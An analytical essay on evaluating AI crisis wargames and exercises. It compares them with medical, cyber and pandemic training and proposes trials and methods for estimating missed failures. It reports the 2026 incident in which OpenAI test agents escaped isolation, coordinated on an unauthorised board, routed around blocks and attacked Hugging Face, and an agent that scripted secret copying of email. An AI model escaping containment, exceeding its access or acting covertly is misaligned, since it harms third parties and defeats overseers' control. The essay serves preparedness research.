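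### What AI wargames have shown so far

Steven Adler's account of playing the AI in the AI 2027 role-play is typical of the evidence. He says in the title that the exercise changed how he thinks about AI risk, and there's no reason to doubt him, but a player's own report can't show whether his new view is more accurate than his old one or whether he would handle a crisis better. Adler also already shared the organisers' view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. A sceptical official might have reacted quite differently to the same exercise.

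In December 2024, thirty students and staff played a three-hour game called Age of Intelligence at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA). Five teams represented major powers and technology companies, and two other players took the roles of an environmental activist and an investigative journalist. HvA evaluated the game with a questionnaire and 11 interviews, partly to understand how people learn from such games. Interviews are a good way to find out what players think they learned, but they don't test whether the players actually learned it.

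The facilitators of Intelligence Rising have watched far more players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that big changes in players' beliefs are possible. Players came to see radical change from AI as something they could discuss seriously, became humbler about strategic plans, and paid more attention to cyber security and computing power. The facilitators caution that these are impressions formed during and immediately after games.

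Some of what the facilitators noticed has other possible explanations. Players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, and usually moved on to catastrophic risks later. But the technology in the game also becomes more dangerous as the turns pass, so players could be responding to the scenario without changing their views. The facilitators also found that players in later years arrived knowing more about AI risk. A facilitator who compared recent players with earlier ones might therefore credit the game with things people had learned from the news.

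The organisers of Intelligence Rising have collected data for a proper evaluation of the game. According to CSER, they survey players before and after the game, observe them during play and ask the facilitator for an assessment. Lara Mani of CSER and colleagues were to report on the effects. In June 2024, the *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) of Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs the game, listed a paper in preparation on how well the game communicates catastrophic risks from AI and how it affects players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. In February 2025, Gruetzemacher and colleagues still expected the results "in due course", and no published version seems to have appeared since.

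The evaluations of Intelligence Rising are the most important missing evidence about training with AI games. They cover games since 2019, when it was still a university project. The charity, founded in 2022, estimates that about 150 people played in the 18 months to April 2024 (it multiplied 19 recorded runs by an assumed average of eight players). Even a modest paper on these players would improve on the evidence now available. Including people who hadn't played would make it more useful, but CSER's description of the method mentions no comparison group. Without one, readers couldn't tell whether a good lecture would have had the same effect.

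### What better-studied exercises achieve

Medicine has the best evidence that simulation can train people. In 2011, David Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies, most of which compared simulation training with no training. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Trainees gained about 1.2 standard deviations in knowledge and 0.8 in most measures of behaviour with patients, and patients' outcomes improved by about 0.5. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations would put the average trainee above nearly nine in ten untrained people.

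These benefits shrink when simulation is compared with other teaching. In a second analysis the following year, Cook and colleagues compared it with methods such as lectures and small-group discussion, and simulation did better by only about 0.3 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.4 for how trainees carried out a task. Most of the benefit in the first analysis came from being taught at all. An AI game that prepares people better than no training might therefore be no better than two hours of reading a good textbook.

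Maternity care provides some of the rare evidence on whether simulation training improves real outcomes. In 2008, Tim Draycott and colleagues reported that after a Bristol hospital trained its staff on mannequins to free babies whose shoulders get stuck during birth, the injury rate in these births fell from 9.3 to 2.3 per cent. The study compared one hospital before and after the training, so something else may have contributed. In a stronger test, Annemarie Fransen and colleagues randomly chose which of 24 Dutch maternity units would send their teams for a day of simulation training. Over the next year, the overall rate of serious complications was about the same in both groups, although injuries from stuck shoulders fell by roughly half in the units with training.

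Staff can practise the skill that improved exactly as they will use it, on an emergency that every large hospital sees. Neither is true of a crisis over runaway AI. Skills also fade. A 2012 review of studies of advanced resuscitation courses, by Chih-Wei Yang and colleagues, found that knowledge and skills declined within six months to a year, with skills declining faster. An official who plays one AI game in 2026 may remember little of it if a crisis comes in 2029.

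Emergency-preparedness exercises are more like AI games because they bring together people from several organisations to deal with a rare disaster, but the evidence that they work is weaker. Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of health emergency exercises in 2017 and found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, but few studies could check this against a real emergency. In 2020, they questioned health workers who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks in England. Those who had previously taken part in exercises felt better prepared. This is encouraging, but it only shows how prepared they felt, and people who join exercises may prepare more anyway.

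In cyber security, the largest trials concern phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. Grant Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system for eight months in a randomised trial. The rates at which trained and untrained employees fell for simulated attacks differed by only 1.7 per cent on average. Daniele Lain and colleagues had earlier studied about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that showing people a training page after they clicked a phishing link could make them more likely to click again.

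These trials show that an organisation can run a sensible-looking exercise for years without noticing that it barely changes behaviour. They don't show that crisis games fail, because a two-second decision about an email isn't much like a cabinet meeting. Researchers could find this out because an employer can send a fake phishing email every month and count the clicks. Organisers of AI games have no equivalent count and would need to create one.

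### Learning or persuasion?

Many organisers want AI games to change what players believe. CSER says the first of Intelligence Rising's three functions is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". Technology Strategy Roleplay says its workshops emphasise the risks and potential harm. The deliberately fast technological progress in Intelligence Rising serves the same aim.

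Imagining an outcome can strengthen people's belief that it will happen without making that belief more accurate. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Each group came to think the result it had imagined was more likely, although neither had received any evidence about the election. Players in AI wargames imagine a future together for several hours, and their choices have consequences in the game, so the effect could easily be larger.

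A change of belief is learning only if it brings a player closer to what the evidence supports. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will do most AI research by 2030, and the best available forecasts are 30 per cent. If she says 25 per cent after the game, she has learned something. If she says 60 per cent, she has moved in the right direction but is now 30 points out instead of 25. Researchers who only asked players how much more concerned they had become would count the second result as the greater success.

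A player whom Intelligence Rising convinced in 2020 that AI progress would be rapid probably ended up closer to the truth, but only by luck, because the game would have been just as convincing if progress had then slowed down.

Games are persuasive partly because players experience the facilitator's opinions as events in the game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a run of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator said that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He may well have been right, but a lecturer who made the same claim would probably have to defend it, perhaps against someone who thought that China would be more reluctant to risk a war over factories it still depended on. In a game, players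 have to accept the ruling and respond to it. The debrief is the natural place to challenge such rulings, if the facilitator leaves time.

The facilitators' own views also changed over years of running the game. They worried more about a race to advanced AI leading to war, and became more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. One reason was that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that many of their players, who came mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western actors. The facilitators were therefore observing how Westerners imagine the Chinese government, which is very weak evidence about how it would behave. If these portrayals can influence people who know the rules as well as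 the designers do, they can also influence an official who plays once.

A wargame can also affect people who did not play it. Axios reported in 2025 that one project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition, although its designers had written a race between companies into the game.

Defenders of awareness-raising can reasonably reply that officials who have never thought about advanced AI don't have a carefully balanced view for a game to upset. Many ignore the subject, and a vivid game may get them to read the evidence for the first time. This is a good argument for using games as an introduction. It also suggests testing whether players go on to read more and whether their answers to factual questions improve.

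Organisers could test whether a game persuades players by running it at two speeds. Half the groups, chosen at random, would play a version in which AI reaches the top of the technology tree in eight years, and the rest would play one in which it takes twenty. All players would read the same material on the real evidence. If players of the fast game leave expecting advanced AI much sooner than players of the slow one, the game is shifting their expectations towards the designers' settings. The organisers would need to explain the experiment to the players before they went home.

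### Learning the wrong habits

Training can also make people worse at their jobs. Trainers call this negative training, and it happens when people learn a habit that works in the exercise but is wrong for the real event.

Unrealistic simulator training may have contributed to a plane crash in 2001. That November, American Airlines Flight 587 met turbulence from another aircraft shortly after leaving New York. The co-pilot swung the rudder hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed his unnecessary rudder movements, and named the sensitivity of the rudder controls and the airline's training programme as contributing factors. In one of the programme's simulator exercises, turbulence rolled the plane much further than it would in flight, while the simulator briefly made the pilot's controls ineffective. The investigators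 concluded that this could have led the co-pilot to overestimate the danger and how forcefully he needed to respond.

The exercise would have scored well on Kirkpatrick's first level, since pilots probably found it exciting and useful. It might also have done well on the second if instructors had tested pilots in the same simulator. Only a test in realistic conditions would have revealed the problem.

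AI games could easily teach bad habits of this kind:

- In Robot Insurgency, the players learn who carried out the attack when the second turn begins, one week later. Officials who have played it may expect the truth to arrive on schedule in a real crisis, and put off decisions until it does.
- In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator almost always asks a team that is about to deploy a transformative AI whether it would prefer to wait. No one is sure to ask a real chief executive this, so players also need to practise raising the question themselves.
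- Even when every country in Intelligence Rising keeps to a safety agreement, a roll of the dice usually helps to decide how the story ends. This is a fair way to represent uncertainty, but players could come away thinking that safety is mostly luck and that careful testing makes little difference.
- In most games, the facilitator's updates are true. In a real incident, the first reports are often wrong, and a company may have reasons to keep them that way.

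No one has checked whether any of these has harmed anyone's judgement. Organisers can reduce the risk with little effort by ending the debrief with a list of the ways the game differed from a real crisis. They could also put an error in one update and correct it a turn later, to see which players had asked for confirmation before the correction.

### A trial that organisers could run

A useful trial would randomly assign officials to three groups. The first would play the game, the second would spend the same time on a briefing and discussion of the same material, and the third would go on a waiting list and play after the trial. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether the game is better than nothing, and comparing the first with the second would show whether the role-play adds anything to the information.

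About a week later, all three groups would face a scenario different enough from the game that players couldn't reuse their moves. If the game was about rogue AI agents attacking infrastructure, the test might begin with a hospital reporting that its scheduling system has altered patients' records, while the developer insists that this is an ordinary fault. Each official would have 45 minutes to write down what to do first, whom to call and what they still need to know. Assessors who don't know which group an official was in would mark the answers using a scheme written before the trial, preferably by people who didn't help design the game.

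Some of the test scenarios should be false alarms. Suppose that before a wargame, officials treat 50 per cent of genuine AI emergencies as emergencies, and 20 per cent of false alarms. Afterwards, the figures are 80 and 50 per cent. If half of all cases are genuine, the officials make the right call 65 per cent of the time both before and after. They treat more cases as emergencies but are no better at telling genuine ones from false alarms. A test with only genuine emergencies would nevertheless show a 30-point improvement.

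The officials would take another test six months later, with another new scenario. By then everyone will have learned something about AI from the news, which is another reason not to let people on the waiting list play until the study ends. The organisers should also report how many people dropped out of each group, because the game will look more effective than it was if only the enthusiastic players come back.

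The number of officials needed depends mostly on what the game is compared with. If the game improved scores by one standard deviation over no training, as medical simulation often does, about 17 officials in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations over a briefing would take about 175 in each group. These figures assume that officials' scores are independent, but people who play together share a facilitator and a debrief. With sessions of 12 and a correlation of 0.1 between scores in the same session, the numbers must be multiplied by a design effect of 2.1, which raises them to about 36 and 370.

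A trial with two groups of 370 would need roughly as many people as there were places filled in the 52 runs that RAND held in a year. RAND could do it, especially as its games last only two hours, but small organisations couldn't. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity, spent about £43,000 in the 18 months covered by its accounts, excluding £150,000 that it passed on for a documentary film. A charity of that size could afford a trial with 60 people in each group if a funder paid for the assessors. Such a trial could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, so it could show that playing the game is better than having no training, but probably not that it is better than a briefing. Several small organisations could pool their results if they agreed on the same test. Technology Strategy Roleplay has said it wants outside experts to help design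 its evaluations.

To learn about behaviour at work, the organisers should examine documents as well as asking people. They could collect each department's plan for an AI incident before the trial and again six months after it, remove the dates and names, and ask reviewers which version is better. Good signs would be a deputy assigned to each important role, or a clear statement of who can order a system to shut down. Because everyone in a department shares one plan, the organisers would have to assign whole departments to the game or the briefing for this part of the trial. Twenty departments would be a reasonable number to start with.

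Researchers can't wait for a series of real AI disasters to measure whether a wargame made decision-makers better prepared, so the closest substitute is an unannounced drill. Some months after the game, someone would phone the department at an inconvenient hour, say that this is an exercise and describe an incident. The organisers would measure how long it took to reach a person with the authority to act. Such drills are mildly unpopular, but players can't do well in them just by remembering the right vocabulary.

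### Exercises inside AI companies

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from October, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of scenarios, and said that it doesn't treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

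Almost nothing is public about how the companies evaluate these exercises. OpenAI's statement doesn't cover who takes part, whether anyone tests the participants afterwards, or whether the exercises have changed any plans.

It also isn't clear what the companies are preparing for. Curi reports that the planning includes testing worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. A company could become very good at influencing legislation without becoming any better at stopping an attack or warning the people it affects. Its exercises would then do very well on Kirkpatrick's fourth level, results, if judged by the company's own goals, even though they hadn't helped anyone else.

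Companies can still evaluate their training more easily than governments can, because they control the systems involved, keep detailed logs and can hold surprise drills. A company could randomly choose half of its on-call teams for an exercise, then stage a simulated escape by an AI agent for all the teams three months later. It could then compare how long the trained and untrained teams took to notice the escape, contain it and tell an outside victim. It could publish those times without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

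## Do wargames find the failures that matter?

Most organisers will never run a trial with hundreds of officials, but anyone can spend an afternoon using a wargame to look for failure modes. If one group of players concludes that nobody in government can order a data centre offline at the weekend, the organisers need to ask a lawyer whether that's true, but they don't need to repeat the game with more groups.

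One run is enough to find a failure that matters, as long as the failure's mechanism (the chain of steps from cause to harm) also works outside the game. But no number of runs can show that organisers have found everything that can go wrong, because they would have to know about failures that no player has mentioned. If a failure has a 10 per cent chance of coming up in any one run, the chance that it comes up at least once is 34 per cent after four runs, 65 per cent after ten and 94 per cent after 26. More runs won't reveal a failure, however, if the scenario leaves no room for it.

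The organisers' list of failure modes can include false alarms, which couldn't really happen, and can leave out real failure modes, which are called misses. If a crisis plan has 25 real faults and a game produces a list of 20, of which 15 are real, there are five false alarms and ten misses. Checking the 20 items will expose the false alarms but not the misses, because the misses aren't on the list. Organisers who write down every worry will miss fewer real faults but list more false alarms, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean the game was good.

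### What RAND's players found

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, starting in the spring of 2025, and the players struggled most with attribution, or working out who had attacked. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war, but wanted China's help if the attackers were terrorists or a rogue AI. The script created the uncertainty about who had attacked, but the conflict between these responses is a real finding, because anyone can check it without playing.

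Smith and colleagues also report that all four groups wanted to shut down endangered machines selectively but doubted that the government could do it. The groups didn't know which infrastructure was most exposed, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the two groups that discussed the public's reaction, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that civilians would wreck machines needed for the recovery.

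Most of the entries are needs, such as a back channel to China, rather than failure modes. The failure behind this need might be that both countries detect the same agents, each suspects the other, and neither has anyone to call. A critic could challenge a failure stated this way, for instance by asking whether the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026 would solve the problem.

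RAND's synthesis on loss of control draws on 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026, which used five scenarios. Two were about energy, in Europe and Korea, and the others were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. Using five scenarios should uncover more failures than running one scenario 26 times, but it leaves only about five runs of each. A failure that can arise in just one scenario, with a 10 per cent chance per run, has about a 41 per cent chance of appearing at least once.

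Players in RAND's ten exercises about an AI-designed virus put better biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list of needs. The underlying failure, a virus spreading widely before anyone notices, is real, but it has little to do with AI, and health officials knew about it long before these games. The players in Shenk and colleagues' exercises did argue about what AI changes, including whether it fundamentally alters biological threats or only makes existing ones worse, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Organisers could measure what the games add by asking a biosecurity expert to list the known failure modes beforehand, then counting only the failures players find that are not on the list.

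Attribution is a recurring problem in RAND's other games. In the Societal Warfare games, players struggled to attribute a mixture of protest, propaganda and sabotage in time to respond. *Inverted Rook* (2026), about a RAND game that doesn't involve AI, describes attacks on American infrastructure during a war abroad, in which officials may not know at first who is responsible, or even whether the disruptions are deliberate. This could mean that attribution is a general weakness, or that RAND's designers favor scenarios in which the attacker is hard to identify, so a real case would be better evidence than another game.

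### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

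| | Robot Insurgency | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 26 deaths, then agents spreading worldwide | Stolen credentials and some private data, mostly at one company; no reported deaths |
| Who identified the source | The briefing for the second turn | OpenAI, whose agents they were |
| Time to identify it | One week, fixed by the script | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| The agents' motive | Unknown | Passing a test |

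Hugging Face knew within days that an AI had attacked it, but not whose AI it was. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company supposed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, apparently to ask whether it was a victim too, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. On 20 July, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so because of the attack, and realised that the attacking AI was OpenAI's.

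The players in Robot Insurgency were right that a victim might be unable to tell where rogue agents came from. They also expected the government to depend on private companies for expertise and information, and in July the two companies worked out the agents' origin between themselves. Players in only one of the four runs said the agents would probably have compromised ordinary communications. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents in the real attack obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Ranking the players' points by how many runs they came up in would have put this one near the bottom.

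RAND shouldn't get credit for the similar timing. The designers chose a week because the second turn needed a start date, and the nine days could easily have been ninety. OpenAI found the source through its own monitoring and a lucky conversation. A company with poorer monitoring, or more to hide, might never have connected the two events.

Smith and colleagues' list contains nothing about a company that causes an attack without knowing it. The suspects they name are China, terrorists, a rogue AI or "some other source". The list also omits an obstacle Hugging Face met when it tried to analyse the attack. The commercial AI models it first used refused to help because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Some of Robot Insurgency's players wanted AI for cyber defence, but the report doesn't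 mention that the AI might refuse.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

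These misses all concern companies, and everyone in Robot Insurgency played an American official. RAND had set out to learn what the government needs, so overlooking an AI company's affairs is partly excusable. But a government that wants to attribute an attack quickly needs to know that it may have come from an American company that hasn't noticed. Adding a player for an AI company, with its own secret briefing, might have revealed this.

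The July incident was too small to test the exercise's most dramatic findings. Nobody had to choose between mobilising around Taiwan and asking China for help, or decide whether to shut down power stations. The incident also can't show how fast attribution would be while agents were still attacking, because Hugging Face had already stopped the activity when the two companies' teams connected, according to OpenAI (2026).

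Outsiders have checked only part of the story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so the account of the warnings in May and of the discovery on 20 July comes mostly from OpenAI. Hugging Face's disclosure independently confirms that, as of 16 July, the company still didn't know the source of the hack.

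### Warnings that came before Covid-19

Pandemic exercises have a longer record, and a real pandemic has since tested their findings. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government departments, health services and local bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, set in the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capacity couldn't meet the extreme demands of such a pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. For example, hospitals planned to discharge patients to free up beds, but local officials doubted that social care services could take them.

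In 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises in which a flu virus from China killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were confused about which federal agency was in charge, states had trouble requesting equipment, and the country couldn't produce enough protective equipment, such as masks.

Much of this happened in 2020. American states competed with one another for masks and ventilators, and in March the federal government moved leadership of the response from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In England, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in the month to mid-April, according to the National Audit Office, and for most of that time they didn't have to test everyone first. Cygnus had correctly identified social care as a weak point but found only part of how it would fail, because the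 exercise examined whether social care had enough capacity, not whether patients would bring the virus with them.

Cygnus's biggest omission came from its starting date. It began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the flu was already widespread, so players didn't have to decide whether to trace contacts or impose a lockdown to stop it. Alice, a smaller British exercise that year, was about MERS, a coronavirus disease, and its participants did raise quarantine and the monitoring of contacts. Alice partly filled the gap Cygnus left, which more runs of Cygnus would not have done.

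Even the correct findings led to few remedies. The UK's Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had fully acted on only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus by the time of the pandemic. Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The government didn't publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so outsiders couldn't ask what had become of the other 14 lessons. The government did draft legislation, which helped ministers pass emergency powers quickly in March 2020. A few lawyers can draft a bill, whereas extra social care capacity costs money every year, even without a pandemic.

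The Americans had less time. The health department's draft report on Crimson Contagion is dated October 2019, three months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19. That was too late to build enough mask factories. But officials had known about the problem for a decade before the exercise and hadn't paid to fix it. The government used up much of its stock of masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced it.

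OpenAI's missed warnings in May suggest that AI companies can fail in the same way. Organisers can't force anyone to act on a finding, but they can make inaction easier to notice. They could give each finding a named owner, an estimated cost and a date when somebody outside the department will check progress. One evening of phone calls is enough to check a goal like "by March, the duty officer can reach all five AI companies within 30 minutes", but nobody could check "improve coordination". Finding out whether the remedy then works takes a separate test.

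### Estimating what the players missed

Organisers can deal with false alarms through an engineering review, in which specialists check each mechanism step by step. One fear, for example, is that rogue agents will cut off the officials trying to stop them. For this to happen, the agents must get into the communication networks, the officials must have no other way to talk, and the people running the data centres must be unwilling to act without an order. A telecoms engineer can judge whether the agents could get into the networks, and emergency planners know what back-up lines the officials have. Reviewers should reject a mechanism only if they can name the step that would fail. Otherwise they may reject one just because it sounds far-fetched, as a reviewer in 2025 might well have done with the idea of hundreds of isolated agents organising an attack on another company.

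How broadly the organisers describe a failure also affects how much gets fixed. After an outage in early July, OpenAI's security team blocked a route that the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to communicate. Someone can fix "agents can use this credential" and cross it off the list, but a fix for "agents that should be isolated can communicate through any system they share" has to cover much more.

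Reviewers can also find some missed failures by asking how each part of a plan could fail, as engineers do with aircraft and factories. They are less likely to notice that two agencies will each wait for the other to act, which is the kind of problem players run into.

Organisers can measure how much players miss by planting faults in the crisis plan before the game. They might plant ten, such as an emergency number that nobody answers at weekends or a legal power that has expired. If the players notice six of the ten, they seem to notice about 60 per cent of faults. If they also find 12 real faults, the plan probably has about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6). This estimate is very rough with only ten planted faults, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for six out of ten is 26 to 88 per cent, which puts the total anywhere from 14 to 46. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which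 case the true total would be higher. The organisers must remove the planted faults from the plan after the game.

Another method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches another batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish. Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program.

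Suppose one set of games finds 12 failure modes in a plan, and another set, with a different team of designers and players, finds 10. Six are on both lists, so the teams have found 16 in all. The first team found six of the second team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60 per cent of whatever is there, and 12 ÷ 0.6 is 20. Chapman's estimator is a version of this calculation that works better with small numbers:

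estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (shared + 1) − 1

Here that gives 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19 failure modes in total, so about three would still be missing. The approximate 95 per cent interval extends up to 25, so the number still missing could be anywhere from zero to nine.

The method assumes that the two teams search independently. If both use a scenario that hides the attacker's identity, both will list attribution as a failure mode, regardless of how good they are at finding faults. The overlap will then be too large and the estimate too low. Suppose three of the six shared failure modes followed directly from the scenario. Setting those three aside leaves lists of nine and seven with three in common, for which the formula gives 19. Adding the three back makes 22, so six failure modes are missing instead of three. This correction can't account for failures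 that neither team could have found. If no one in either set of games plays an AI company, the estimate will leave out most of what can go wrong inside one.

Some faults are also easier to notice than others, which has the same effect because both teams find the easy ones. When Lionel Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on real software inspections in 2000, they found that no version was accurate enough with too few inspectors and the estimates could be far too low. Organisers should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum. If the teams have found 16 faults, an estimate of 19 doesn't justify stopping, though an estimate of 60 would be a very good reason to continue.

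Coders also need to match failures carefully between the two sets of games. Counting "nobody can order a shutdown" and "unclear legal authority over data centres" as two different failures makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. The same thing happens if the two sets of games are about different problems, such as a cyberattack and a virus. The teams should use different scenarios to test the same plan, and the organisers should remove false alarms before counting.

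RAND's syntheses would make a poor pair for this calculation. The one on loss of control and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each draw on 26 games. Both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and overlap in time, so they may count some of the same runs, and all the games use RAND's platform and method. A better second list would come from people outside RAND, and it needn't come from a game. A few cyber security experts working through the same crisis plan at their desks would probably be cheaper, and their blind spots would be less like the players'.

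Organisers can also check their games against real incidents. METR has documented 44 cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions, according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). They could take the cases that happened after their games and count how many of the mechanisms their players had identified. Many of these cases would be small and strange. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them, as Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports. Players acting as a cabinet are unlikely to think of that, which may not matter, but it would matter if players testing a company's own safeguards missed it.

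This record has gaps too. The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that AI companies may not report even the incidents they identify, and an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. A game could do well against the public record and still miss the failures that companies keep quiet about. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes the names and publishes what happened. If staff at AI companies had a similar system, organisers could compare their lists with failures that were never made public.
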